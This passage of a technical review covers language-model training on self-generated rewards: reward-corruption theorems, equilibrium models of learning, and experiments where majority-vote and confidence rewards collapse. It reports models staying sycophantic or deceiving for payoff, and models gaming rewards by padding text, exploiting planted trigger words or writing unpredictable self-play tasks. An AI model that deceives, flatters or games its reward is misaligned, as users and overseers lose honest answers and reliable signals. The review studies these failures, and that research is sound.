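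They measure failure by *regret*, which is the true reward that the best possible policy would have earned minus what the agent's policy earned. Their "no free lunch" theorem states that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then any policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{\mu}\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi)\;\ge\;\frac12\,\max_{\pi'}\max_{\mu}\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi')$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the possible worlds and $\pi'$ over all policies. In the worst case, even the most careful policy has at least half the regret of the worst one.

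The proof pairs each world with its mirror image. If a state has a true reward of $r$ in one world, it has $1-r$ in the other, and the corruption function changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both and therefore behaves identically. Suppose that over 100 steps the best policy can earn 100 and the worst earns 0. An agent that earns 70 in one world earns 30 in its mirror image, so its regrets are 30 and 70. The two regrets add up to 100 for any policy, so no policy can keep both below 50. For the robot, the mirror image is a world where the reward for standing in the shower is genuine and the reward for baking cakes is the error.

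The proof is complete and covers every possible learning method, but it makes the extreme assumption that any corruption is possible. Under that assumption, the observed reward has no dependable connection to the true one, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. It concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often real feedback misleads a learner. In practice, it means that any guarantee must assume something about how the feedback can go wrong.

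Another theorem assumes that only a few states have false rewards, that the agent can reach and stay in any state, and that many states have high true rewards. Even then, in some sets of possible worlds, an agent's average regret approaches $1-1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states whose rewards might be false. With ten such states, this is 0.9 on a scale where the maximum reward is 1. The result applies to an agent that trusts the observed reward. It also applies to one that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, as long as its initial beliefs lead it to prefer one state after exploring. Two false rewards are enough to deceive the agent if the state it prefers is really the worst and a state that looks bad is really the best.

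Everitt and colleagues' corruption function stays fixed, whereas a majority-vote reward changes with the policy. The mirror-image argument still applies. In the earlier example, the model gave 12 five times and the correct answer, 14, three times. If the correct answer had been 12, the same starting model with the same random samples would have received the same votes and made the same updates. Nothing that happens during training depends on which answer is true, so any tendency toward the truth must come from the starting model, or from the prompts and the way they interact during training.

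### Feedback of unknown reliability

*Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, called an *identifiability gap*. It arises when the learner can't observe whether a given piece of feedback is reliable, a single misleading experience can look just like a rare but truthful one, and the learner's current beliefs affect what it experiences next.

Their proposition concerns algorithms that rely only on immediate signals, such as the reward, the training loss or the size of the update. It states that such an algorithm can, in some cases, converge smoothly and even perform well while forming biased beliefs that it cannot correct without outside labels of reliability. Zhang and colleagues support this with the intuition that truthful feedback in an unpredictable world varies a lot but is right on average, whereas systematically false feedback can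 be very consistent. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high gives steady readings, and taking more of them doesn't reveal the error.

This is much weaker than the no-free-lunch theorem. Zhang and colleagues offer an intuition rather than a derivation, and they claim only that failures exist, not that they are common. That claim is easy to believe, since a pair of mirror-image worlds is an example. It is harder to see how the claim supports their proposed remedy, self-diagnosis, which uses patterns in the learner's own behaviour over time to judge whether feedback is reliable. Self-diagnosis would fail in any case where only outside labels could reveal the error. It can help only where misleading feedback leaves a recognisable trace, and they acknowledge that sometimes there may be none.

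### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Economists have studied a similar kind of stability among people who learn from the results of their own choices. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player chooses the best strategy given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but can be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, an employee who believes that the manager would refuse any request for a raise never asks for one, and so never finds out that the manager would have agreed.

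A Nash equilibrium, the usual standard in game theory, also requires each player to respond optimally to what the others would actually do. Nash and self-confirming equilibria sometimes lead to the same behaviour, but it is hard to say exactly when. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample to a theorem by Fudenberg and Levine on this point.

A language model that never samples the correct answer is in a similar position, even with a gold reward. With that reward, exploration could reveal the mistake, whereas under majority voting the correct answer could still be outvoted once it appeared.

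*Berk–Nash equilibrium* extends the idea to learners whose model of the world cannot represent the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk–Nash Equilibrium*, require each player to act optimally on a belief that fits the evidence best among those the player considers possible. The fit depends on the player's own behaviour. For a single learner, the best-fitting parameters are

$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_a \pi(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$$

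where $\pi(a)$ is how often the learner takes action $a$, $Q$ is the true distribution of results, and $Q_\theta$ is the distribution that the learner's model predicts. An action that the learner never takes has a weight of zero, so errors about it cost nothing. For the actions it does take, the learner may see that its predictions are poor and still have no better model to switch to.

Self-confirming equilibrium is the special case in which the learner's set of models includes the true one. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) reviews what is known about such learners, alone and in groups, when their actions determine the data they see.

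### Applying the theory to language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu et al., 2026) uses Berk–Nash equilibrium to explain why language models may persist in *sycophancy*, agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. In its model, an agent can give a sycophantic or an honest response, which a human or automated rater approves with probability $p_S$ or $p_H$, respectively. The agent does not know these probabilities and wrongly assumes that they add up to 1. It therefore uses a single number, $\theta$, as the probability that sycophancy wins approval, and $1-\theta$ as the probability that honesty does.

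If the agent is sycophantic a fraction $\pi_S$ of the time, the best-fitting value is

$$\theta^*=\pi_S\,p_S+(1-\pi_S)(1-p_H)$$

and it prefers sycophancy whenever this exceeds 0.5. Suppose raters approve of 60% of sycophantic responses and 80% of honest ones. An agent that is always sycophantic sees 60% approval and concludes that honesty would get only 40%. Its prediction for what it does is exactly right, so it has no reason to change. An agent that is always honest sees 80% approval, concludes that sycophancy would get 20%, and stays honest.

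If one in five of the sycophantic agent's responses is honest, the agent observes that raters approve of 80% of those honest responses, but the best-fitting $\theta$ is still 0.52. The agent keeps preferring sycophancy because its model can't represent a world in which raters usually approve of both kinds of response. With these approval rates, its preference changes only if more than a quarter of its responses are honest.

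The outcomes depend on whether each approval rate is above or below 0.5, as these examples show:

| Approval of sycophancy | Approval of honesty | Agent that assumes the rates add up to 1 | Agent that knows both rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | Honest | Honest |
| 70% | 30% | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| 60% | 80% | Either, depending on where it starts | Honest |
| 30% | 40% | Switches back and forth | Honest |

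The last column is a demanding comparison because even an agent with a correct set of models could remain sycophantic if it had never tried honesty. A modest amount of exploration, however, would reveal its mistake.

Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on models from six families, including GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. For each pair of approval rates on a ten-by-ten grid, a model made 50 choices in a row, and each prompt included its ten most recent choices and their results. The models' behaviour broadly matched the predictions. They were reliably honest when only honesty had a high approval rate, varied widely between runs when both rates were high, and switched most often when both were low.

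A second experiment gave models a payoff of 100 for successful deception, −100 for being caught and 10 for honesty. Deception has a higher expected payoff than honesty only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. Models whose system prompts led them to believe this chance was at most 10% kept deceiving almost every time, even as the true chance approached 100%. Those led to believe it was at least 90% almost never deceived, even when the true chance was zero. Xu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that prior beliefs can outweigh experience. Since the prompts supplied those beliefs, the results may partly reflect how closely models follow instructions.

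Neither experiment changed the models' weights, and the feedback came from a simulated environment, not from the models themselves. The study therefore supports the theory as an account of how models adapt within a conversation, but it does not show whether training on self-generated rewards produces the same equilibria. The theory also assumes real consequences that could in principle expose a wrong belief, which a majority-vote reward does not provide.

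### Why feedback cannot correct itself

Schaul (2024) makes the general argument most directly in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. He considers a closed system, which receives no outside information once it is running. An observer outside the system judges whether the agent is improving, but the agent can't receive that judgement, so it must learn from a substitute that its designers set up in advance, such as a reward function or a critic.

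Reinforcement learning can correct bad behaviour, because such behaviour earns low rewards and becomes less common. In Schaul's words, "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself." Detecting a wrong reward requires a second signal, and if that signal also comes from inside the system, it may be wrong too. This argument rests on the definition of a closed system and is not a theorem about any particular algorithm. It leaves open how good the initial feedback is and how quickly it goes wrong.

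Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system could master any skill if it had informative feedback aligned with the observer's goals, a wide enough range of experience, and enough computing resources. His example is an agent that writes mathematical proofs and earns a reward whenever a program such as Lean verifies a new one. In principle, it could keep building on its own results until it proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem when he wrote. But he notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty because the verifier is reliable. He considers AI models' judgements of language more generally to be exploitable, especially when training changes the kind of text they must judge.

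He also thinks some problems can be corrected later, since undesirable behaviour may be easier to detect once it has appeared than to prevent. That helps only if whoever checks for it uses a standard different from the one used in the system's own feedback.

### When consistency is evidence

Defenders of self-generated rewards can accept all of this and still expect the rewards to work, because language models already have a great deal of knowledge before reinforcement learning begins. Comparing several attempts at a problem can bring out knowledge that a single attempt misses. Agreement among the attempts is then evidence that an answer is correct, if errors are independent enough or checking an answer is easier than producing it.

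Independence matters because solvers that err independently tend to give different wrong answers. Suppose two solvers are each right 70% of the time, make their errors independently, and spread their wrong answers evenly over ten possibilities. When they agree, they are right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that a fifth of the questions lead both solvers to the same wrong answer, while each is still right 70% of the time overall. When they agree, they are then right only about 75% of the time, which is only slightly better than one solver alone.

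Drawing more samples from one model doesn't provide this kind of independence, because a larger vote only identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably. The solvers' errors need to have independent causes, for example because the solvers have different training data or use different methods. Only measurement can show how independent those causes are.

Everitt and colleagues prove a version of this reply that assumes a limit on the number of false sources instead of independence. If at most $q$ sources of feedback are false, and the agent can observe each reward from more than $2q$ sources, the majority must be right, so three sources are enough when one is false. A single trusted source is also enough. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other source to check a falsely high reward against. But the guarantee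 fails without a limit on $q$, since an agent can't distinguish sources that are all correct from sources that all share the same error.

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one because it may require different work. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but multiplying 83 by 97 confirms them immediately. Samuel's look-ahead had a similar advantage, since playing out a few moves could expose a loss of pieces that the direct score had missed.

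Rewarding a model for answers its checker accepts can help only if the checker accepts a larger share of the model's correct answers than of its wrong ones. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time, and its checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. About 66% of the accepted answers are then correct, so rewarding acceptance should improve the model. If the checker can't distinguish the model's mistakes from its correct answers and accepts 90% of both, only 30% of the accepted answers are correct, the same as before checking.

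The advantage must also persist during training. If the checker always gives the same verdict on the same response, and training removes every response it rejects while keeping the others in their original proportions, the model reaches 66% accuracy and the checker accepts everything it writes. About a third of its answers are still wrong, but they earn the same reward as the correct ones, so further training with that checker provides no signal to remove them.

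## Long training runs without correct answers

Researchers can't tell from an early improvement how long a self-generated reward will keep working. The best evidence comes from long runs in which they also train a second copy of the model on the same questions, with rewards based on the correct answers. In most of these comparisons, the two copies improve together at first. Then the accuracy of the copy trained on the self-generated reward levels off and falls, even though its reward keeps rising.

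### Keeping pace with gold rewards

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, on majority-vote rewards. They used three sets of problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past years of the AIME (an American school competition), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder set drawn mainly from a competition-training website. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 responses to each. The training algorithm, RLOO, is similar to GRPO but does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. They tested the model on problems kept out of training, from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and another competition, AMC.

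On every training set, peak accuracy was about double the untrained model's. With MATH and AIME problems, the peak matched gold-reward training to within statistical uncertainty. With DAPO, accuracy at first rose as fast as under gold rewards, peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about 75% of the final gold result, and then fell, while accuracy under gold rewards kept improving. At 16 problems per step, the model had seen at most 55% of DAPO by the peak, so repeated questions did not cause the decline.

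The two stable runs may have been too short to collapse. Training on MATH also led to collapse after more than two passes through the data, or roughly 1,500 steps. Ten passes through the 919 AIME problems take only about 575 steps, which is around where the DAPO run peaked. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also stayed stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, and its results on AIME were mixed.

The pseudo-labels can also improve for a while. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on unlabelled test questions, a majority vote among 32 of its responses became slightly more accurate than before training.

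On DAPO, test accuracy dropped abruptly, and the self-generated reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped at the same point. By step 1,200, the model was in the collapsed state described earlier, answering 1 to every question.

Shafayat and colleagues ran two variations that help to explain this. In the first, they used the untrained model's majority votes as fixed labels. Training stayed stable and reached similar accuracy, although the labels included the untrained model's mistakes. A model that answers 1 to everything earns no reward on a question whose fixed label is 12, so fixed labels remove the reward for this kind of collapse. In the second, they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, picking problems either by how often the untrained model was correct or by how often it agreed with itself. Accuracy held up for three passes in both cases. In the run on problems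 picked by correctness, the self-generated reward soon settled at around 0.9, which left little to learn from. They note that longer training might still cause a collapse.

Fixed labels are not always enough, however. He and colleagues sampled responses to 1,024 problems, fixed the rewards, and updated the model 1,024 times without sampling again. The model came to agree completely with the majority, while its accuracy on three test sets fell to zero. Both the responses and the labels were out of date, so the model was learning from text it might no longer have produced.

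### Five rewards and four settings

The most thorough test of whether poor settings caused the decline comes from He and colleagues (ICLR 2026). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a general-purpose model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO. With 64 problems per step, one pass through the dataset took about 270 steps. By default, they used eight responses per problem and no KL penalty.

Majority-vote training matched or beat gold-reward training early on, but its accuracy later fell on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Scores were low throughout, at roughly 2% to 10% on AIME 2024 and 24% to 36% on AMC. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so each is worth about three percentage points. Averaging over 32 responses per question reduces sampling noise but doesn't add questions to the test.

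*Reward accuracy*, the share of responses that receive the same reward from the vote as they would from the answer key, also fell. This measure can change even when the pseudo-label doesn't. Suppose the winning answer is wrong and has 20% of the responses, while the correct answer has 5%. The other 75% are wrong and receive zero under both rewards, so reward accuracy is 75%. If the winning answer grows to 90% while the correct one stays at 5%, reward accuracy drops to 5%. Reward accuracy can therefore fall because the model gives the same wrong answers more often, even if no new wrong answers win the vote.

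He and colleagues then varied four settings one at a time. With the majority-vote reward, the results were:

| Setting | Values compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6 to 1.2 | Low values made the labels unstable early; 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak |
| Problems per update | 1 to 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 |
| KL penalty | None or 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps |
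| Responses per problem | 4 to 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; 4 and 8 lasted the full pass |

The number of problems per update matters because the program samples and scores 64 problems at a time. If it updates the model after every problem, the last update uses rewards based on the model as it was 63 updates earlier.

Larger groups identify the model's most common answer more reliably. They are also less often unanimous, so they keep updating the model for longer. If 95% of responses give the same answer, about 66% of groups of eight are unanimous, compared with 19% of groups of 32.

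He and colleagues repeated the tuning for four confidence rewards: self-certainty, token-level entropy, the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, and the probability of the whole response. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. A longer run that combined the most stable choices still collapsed around 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes through the data.

For this model and dataset, tuning delayed the collapse from step 20 to about step 1,000 but did not prevent it. He and colleagues suggest that the cause is a fundamental limitation rather than poor engineering. The consistent pattern makes this plausible, but the tuning varied one setting at a time, so some combination of settings might still prevent the collapse. Self-certainty was a partial exception, since it remained stable with any number of responses per problem, though it improved accuracy very little. Most of the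 tuning runs also lasted only one pass.

### How the failures differ

Because these runs share a model, a dataset and a training algorithm, they show how the choice of reward affects the failure. Rewarding the probability of the whole response favours short responses, since each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response has a probability of about 0.12 and a 40-token response about 0.015. The model trained with this reward became more confident, and its answers became too short.

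The two entropy-like rewards average over tokens, which removes that penalty on length but lets a model raise its reward by padding its response. If a 100-token solution has an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each raises the reward from −0.50 to about −0.13 without changing the solution. The models trained on these rewards filled their responses with repetition.

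Majority voting and self-certainty caused a slower decline, and neither led to a full collapse within one pass. He and colleagues think the decline was slower under majority voting because it operates on final answers, so it doesn't directly reward short or repetitive text. They think self-certainty also caused a slower decline because it uses a comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider a less aggressive target than probability itself.

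That ranking may not carry over to other models. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. In one, a mathematics model collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty but stayed stable with majority voting. The two studies used different models, problems and response lengths, so it isn't clear which difference matters.

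### From one question to thousands

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems for 100 steps, using the average log-probability of its tokens as the reward. On 22 problems, the model became more confident in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The result depended largely on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct, even if the model's most likely answer was initially wrong.

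They then trained the model on each of six other problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong. Training reinforced those errors, but the model's answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so their answers were probably easy to correct. Training on a wrong answer can therefore improve answers to other problems, but this experiment doesn't establish how often that happens.

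They tested dataset size by training on between 32 and 16,384 DAPO problems with the majority-vote reward. Each run lasted 600 steps of 32 problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those with 512 or more did not. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, and the 32-problem runs never collapsed while the 512-problem runs always did. Because every run had the same number of steps, longer training does not explain why the runs on larger sets failed.

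Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model's answers to each question in a small set soon agree, which ends the updates, whereas a large set keeps supplying questions on which its answers differ. Giving the same answer to every question then becomes an easy way to increase agreement. A second, compatible explanation, from He and colleagues, is that small sets change the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a smaller change could also result from the updates stopping.

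In the 32-problem runs, agreement approached 100% but the average gold reward stayed below 0.3, so the model must have settled on a wrong answer to most of the problems.

A more extreme run used 32 problems chosen because the untrained model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. At a few early steps, the most common answer was correct for one or two problems, but after step 100 it was correct for none. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* examines why updates based on wrong answers can do this.

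Small sets can also produce improvements that go beyond reinforcing the original majority answers. He and colleagues trained two mathematics models on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 without showing them the answers:

| Model | Majority vote of 1,024 responses before training | Average single response after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

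If training had only made each initial majority unanimous, the right-hand figures could not have exceeded the left-hand ones by this much, so some initially wrong majorities must have changed to correct answers. The convergence theorem assumes that this never happens, and the single-problem runs suggest that it is uncommon when a question is trained alone. A likely reason is that training on some questions changed the answers to others. The gains equal about three and a half questions for the smaller model and five for the larger.

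### Which models improve

Rahman and colleagues compared models from the Qwen and Llama families on mathematics and science, using 1,024 training problems. Majority voting produced lasting improvement only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its reward rose.

These training sets were easier than a real set of unlabelled questions would be. For each model, Rahman and colleagues used an answer key to keep only problems that it had solved between one and 15 times in 16 attempts. This makes the failures more striking, and the success of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B less informative about questions that nobody can answer.

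To find out what distinguishes successful models, Rahman and colleagues examined runs with gold rewards on only eight problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to approach its maximum training reward and gained 29.7 percentage points on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Faster progress on the training reward thus went with a smaller gain on MATH-500, and they interpret the fast progress as memorisation.

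The Llama model's responses were more varied than those of the Qwen models, so lack of variety doesn't explain the difference. But its reasoning supported its final answer less often, even when that answer was correct. Rahman and colleagues call this property *faithfulness* and measured it by having another language model, OpenAI's o3, judge the responses.

They then tried to give a Llama model the missing qualities before reinforcement learning. They trained some versions of Llama-3.2-3B-Base on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned the models on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning or only final solutions. Under majority voting, only the versions trained on full reasoning improved substantially. The extra mathematical text increased their gains but did not help without the reasoning examples.

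This is good evidence that the starting model matters, since the same reward worked or failed depending on earlier training. It is weaker evidence that faithfulness is the cause, because learning from worked reasoning changes much else about a model, including the length and accuracy of its responses.

He and colleagues also found large differences between starting models. Under majority voting, reward accuracy fell to almost zero by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on reasoning stayed above 80%. Larger models were not more stable, and Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

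From such runs they derived the *Model Collapse Step*, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also improved more when trained with gold rewards, and finding the collapse step took less than a fifth as many tokens as full gold-reward training. Training needs no correct answers, but measuring reward accuracy as they define it does, because it compares each reward with the gold one. Their description of the method as needing no correct answers is therefore true only of the training.

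All of these models have 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests are in mathematics. The results show that decline is common across several rewards and two model families, but it can't be assumed to start at the same step in much larger systems or in open-ended writing. He and colleagues also cite concerns that Qwen models may already have been trained on some of the test problems, in which case part of the early improvement could be recall.

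### Correct reasoning, constant answer

Rahman and colleagues report that by the end of its science run, Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer whatever the question. Since all its responses agreed, each earned the full reward of 1. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sugar solution of a given concentration. The model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose (0.2 moles at 342 grams per mole), then gave its final answer as 0. Another question asked for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque $\tau_0$ and a resistance proportional to speed, with constant $k$. The model derived the correct formula, $\tau_0/k$, and again answered 0.

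The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it gave the model no incentive to abandon sound reasoning or to use its result in the final answer. The model still had the knowledge needed to answer correctly, and its written reasoning showed this, but a program that recorded only agreement among answers would have shown a perfect score.

### Collapse and lock-in in the same experiments

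The clearest outcomes can be sorted by whether the model's behaviour broke down across questions or settled on plausible errors to particular ones:

| Run | Behaviour at the end | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues, majority vote on DAPO | Incoherent text, then 1 every time | Collapse |
| He and colleagues, probability reward | Overly short responses | Collapse |
| He and colleagues, entropy-like rewards | Repeated tokens | Collapse |
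| Rahman and colleagues, majority vote on science | Sound reasoning, then 0 every time | Collapse of the final answer only |
| He and colleagues, single problems with a persistent wrong answer | Growing confidence in that answer | Lock-in |
| He and colleagues, 32 problems with wrong majorities | Agreement on wrong answers, with better test scores | Lock-in |

The slow decline under majority voting in He and colleagues' main experiment is harder to classify. Average test accuracy would fall if the model locked in wrong answers to more and more questions, or if it were starting to favour one answer everywhere. Telling these apart requires tracking the answers to individual questions, as the smaller experiments did. Averages can be misleading, as in the last row of the table, where test scores rose while the model was wrong about everything it trained on.

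That run also gives the best indication of how long lock-in can last. Between steps 100 and 600, the program took about 16,000 votes on the 32 problems, and the correct answer never won. The collapsed states also lasted for hundreds of steps. Shafayat and colleagues' model was answering 1 at least 600 steps after its peak, and neither they nor Rahman and colleagues report a recovery under the same reward. These are minimum durations, because the runs ended while the models were still in those states.

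## Experiments that plant errors or remove checks

In the long runs, the model's answers and its rewards changed together, so researchers have to change one thing at a time to find out what causes the damage. Some plant known errors in a correct reward or a known misconception in a model. Others remove a single check from a training loop that otherwise works.

### Measuring how a reward goes wrong

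Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating System Bias in Self-Rewarding RL*, a paper that later appeared at the ICML conference as *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, define three measures of a faulty reward. *Reward noise* is the average difference between the reward $r_i$ and the gold reward $r_i^*$ over a group of $G$ responses:

$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-r_i^*|$$

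*Policy-reward coupling* measures how closely the rewards follow the model's own answers:

$$\rho_{\text{selfbias}}=1-\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i-\tilde r_i|$$

Here $\tilde r_i$ is the reward that the model's own majority vote would give. Majority-vote training therefore always has a coupling of 1.

The remaining measure, *skew*, compares two kinds of error. An over-reward gives a wrong response more than it deserves, and an under-reward gives a correct response less. If FP and FN are the average over-reward and under-reward per response, and $a$ is the model's accuracy, then

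$$\rho_{\text{symbias}}=\frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}}-\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The second fraction is the ratio that random flips would produce, because these affect correct and wrong responses in proportion to their numbers. A negative skew means more over-reward than random flips would cause.

In the earlier example, five responses ended in 12 and three in the correct answer, 14. The majority vote gives all eight the wrong reward, so the noise is 1. FN is 3/8 and FP is 5/8, so FN/FP is 0.6. If the model is right 60% of the time across all questions, random flips would produce a ratio of 1.5, and the skew is 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9.

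### Changing one measure at a time

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 arithmetic problems that they generated themselves, so the model could not have seen them before. They set the noise by flipping some of the gold rewards at random. They then set the skew by changing how many flips fell on correct and wrong responses, and finally set the coupling by tying the rewards to the model's answers.

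More noise slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, and beyond a certain level training collapsed. At a fixed noise level, accuracy was higher when the errors leaned toward under-reward, which weakens the push toward a correct answer, than toward over-reward, which makes a wrong answer more likely. Stronger coupling helped when the majority answer was right and did harm when it was wrong. At equal noise, errors that depended on the model's own answers did more damage than errors that did not. Tan and colleagues show these results as learning curves for one small model, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

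A further experiment has exact figures. They trained the model on majority votes and used the correct answers to repair some of the rewards:

| Rewards repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Repairing about a third of the over-rewards thus helped as much as repairing every under-reward. The comparison isn't quite even, because there are at least as many over-rewards as under-rewards to repair. Under majority voting, errors occur only when a wrong answer wins the vote, and that answer has at least as many responses as the correct one.

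The definitions also explain why repairing only the over-rewards works so well. When a wrong answer wins the vote, every other response already gets zero reward. Repairing the over-rewards gives the winning responses zero too, so the group produces no update. The model then trains only on questions where the vote was right. It reached 96% without being rewarded for any correct answer that had lost the vote, so ignoring the wrong votes was enough in this setting.

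### Errors a model can learn to trigger

Over-rewards are not always so harmful. If a reward gives wrong responses a 1 with probability FPR and correct responses a 0 with probability FNR, the average reward is $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ for a correct response and FPR for a wrong one. The difference is

$$J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}$$

With an FPR of 30% and an FNR of 20%, $J$ is 0.5, and it stays 0.5 if the two rates are swapped. According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a model trained with such random errors still learns when $J$ is positive and gets worse when $J$ is negative.

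In experiments with random errors, rewarding wrong answers was only slightly more harmful than failing to reward correct ones, if at all. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a programming experiment in which the best reward was 0.878 with 50% false positives and 5% false negatives, and 0.896 with the rates reversed. With 50% false positives and 15% false negatives, it was 0.886, compared with 0.860 when those rates were reversed. Each setting had essentially one run, and the paper warns against concluding from such swaps that one type of error is generally preferable.

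The results change when a model can learn to trigger the error. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models from different families on sums of decimal numbers and planted errors that depended on the response. In one run, any response containing the word "Certainly" earned the full reward, and in another, the word was "python". Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, report accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% under correct rewards.

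The two words had different effects because the model associated them with different ways of answering. It mostly kept its sound arithmetic when it added "Certainly" at the start, but with "python" it wrote imitation code and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that a planted trigger did the most damage if it was already common before training and usually accompanied wrong answers.

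False negatives were much less harmful, even in large numbers. When the reward function rejected every answer written in English, nearly all correct answers initially received no reward. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

The initial error rate predicted final accuracy poorly. In one test, Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one, and accuracy levelled off early. When they rewarded only errors on one side, fewer wrong answers qualified, but final accuracy was lower, especially for one of the models.

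A wrong majority vote fits their description of a damaging trigger. Responses are rewarded for giving the most common answer, which is by definition already frequent and, on that question, always wrong. But unlike "python", this trigger differs from question to question, so the damage need not spread unless the model finds one answer it can use for every question.

### Removing the gate from a self-play loop

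The experiments so far used a fixed set of questions, but in *self-play* the model also writes them. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied self-play in *Survive or Collapse*, using Qwen3-4B-Base, a general-purpose model with four billion parameters. The model acts as the *proposer* under one prompt, writing a short Python program and an input, and as the *solver* under another, predicting the program's output. A *gate* controls which tasks enter the solver's training pool. When the gate is on, it runs each program twice and admits the task only if the program finishes without an error and gives the same output both times. When it is off, every readable task gets in.

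The solver's reward depends either on whether its response matches the program's real output or on the share of 16 responses that give the same answer. If 12 responses agree, each of them earns 0.75. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight new attempts, so harder tasks earn more. Success means matching the real output if the proposer is truth-checked, and matching the output the proposer claimed if it is unchecked.

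Python programs can have unpredictable outputs, and the model has already seen a lot of Python. So Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small invented language with 15 operators, in which every valid expression outputs exactly one integer.

| Proposer | Solver's reward | Gate | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Truth-checked | Real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
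| Truth-checked | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Unchecked | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Truth-checked | Real output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Unchecked | Real output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Truth-checked | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Unchecked | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, a solver that was never given a correct answer did almost as well as one trained on real outputs. Every Python run failed with the gate off, including those that used real outputs. In those runs, the proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on random ordering, number formatting or side effects. The proposer's reward encourages this because an unpredictable program earns close to the maximum. The twin language has no such programs, and solvers trained on its real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy.

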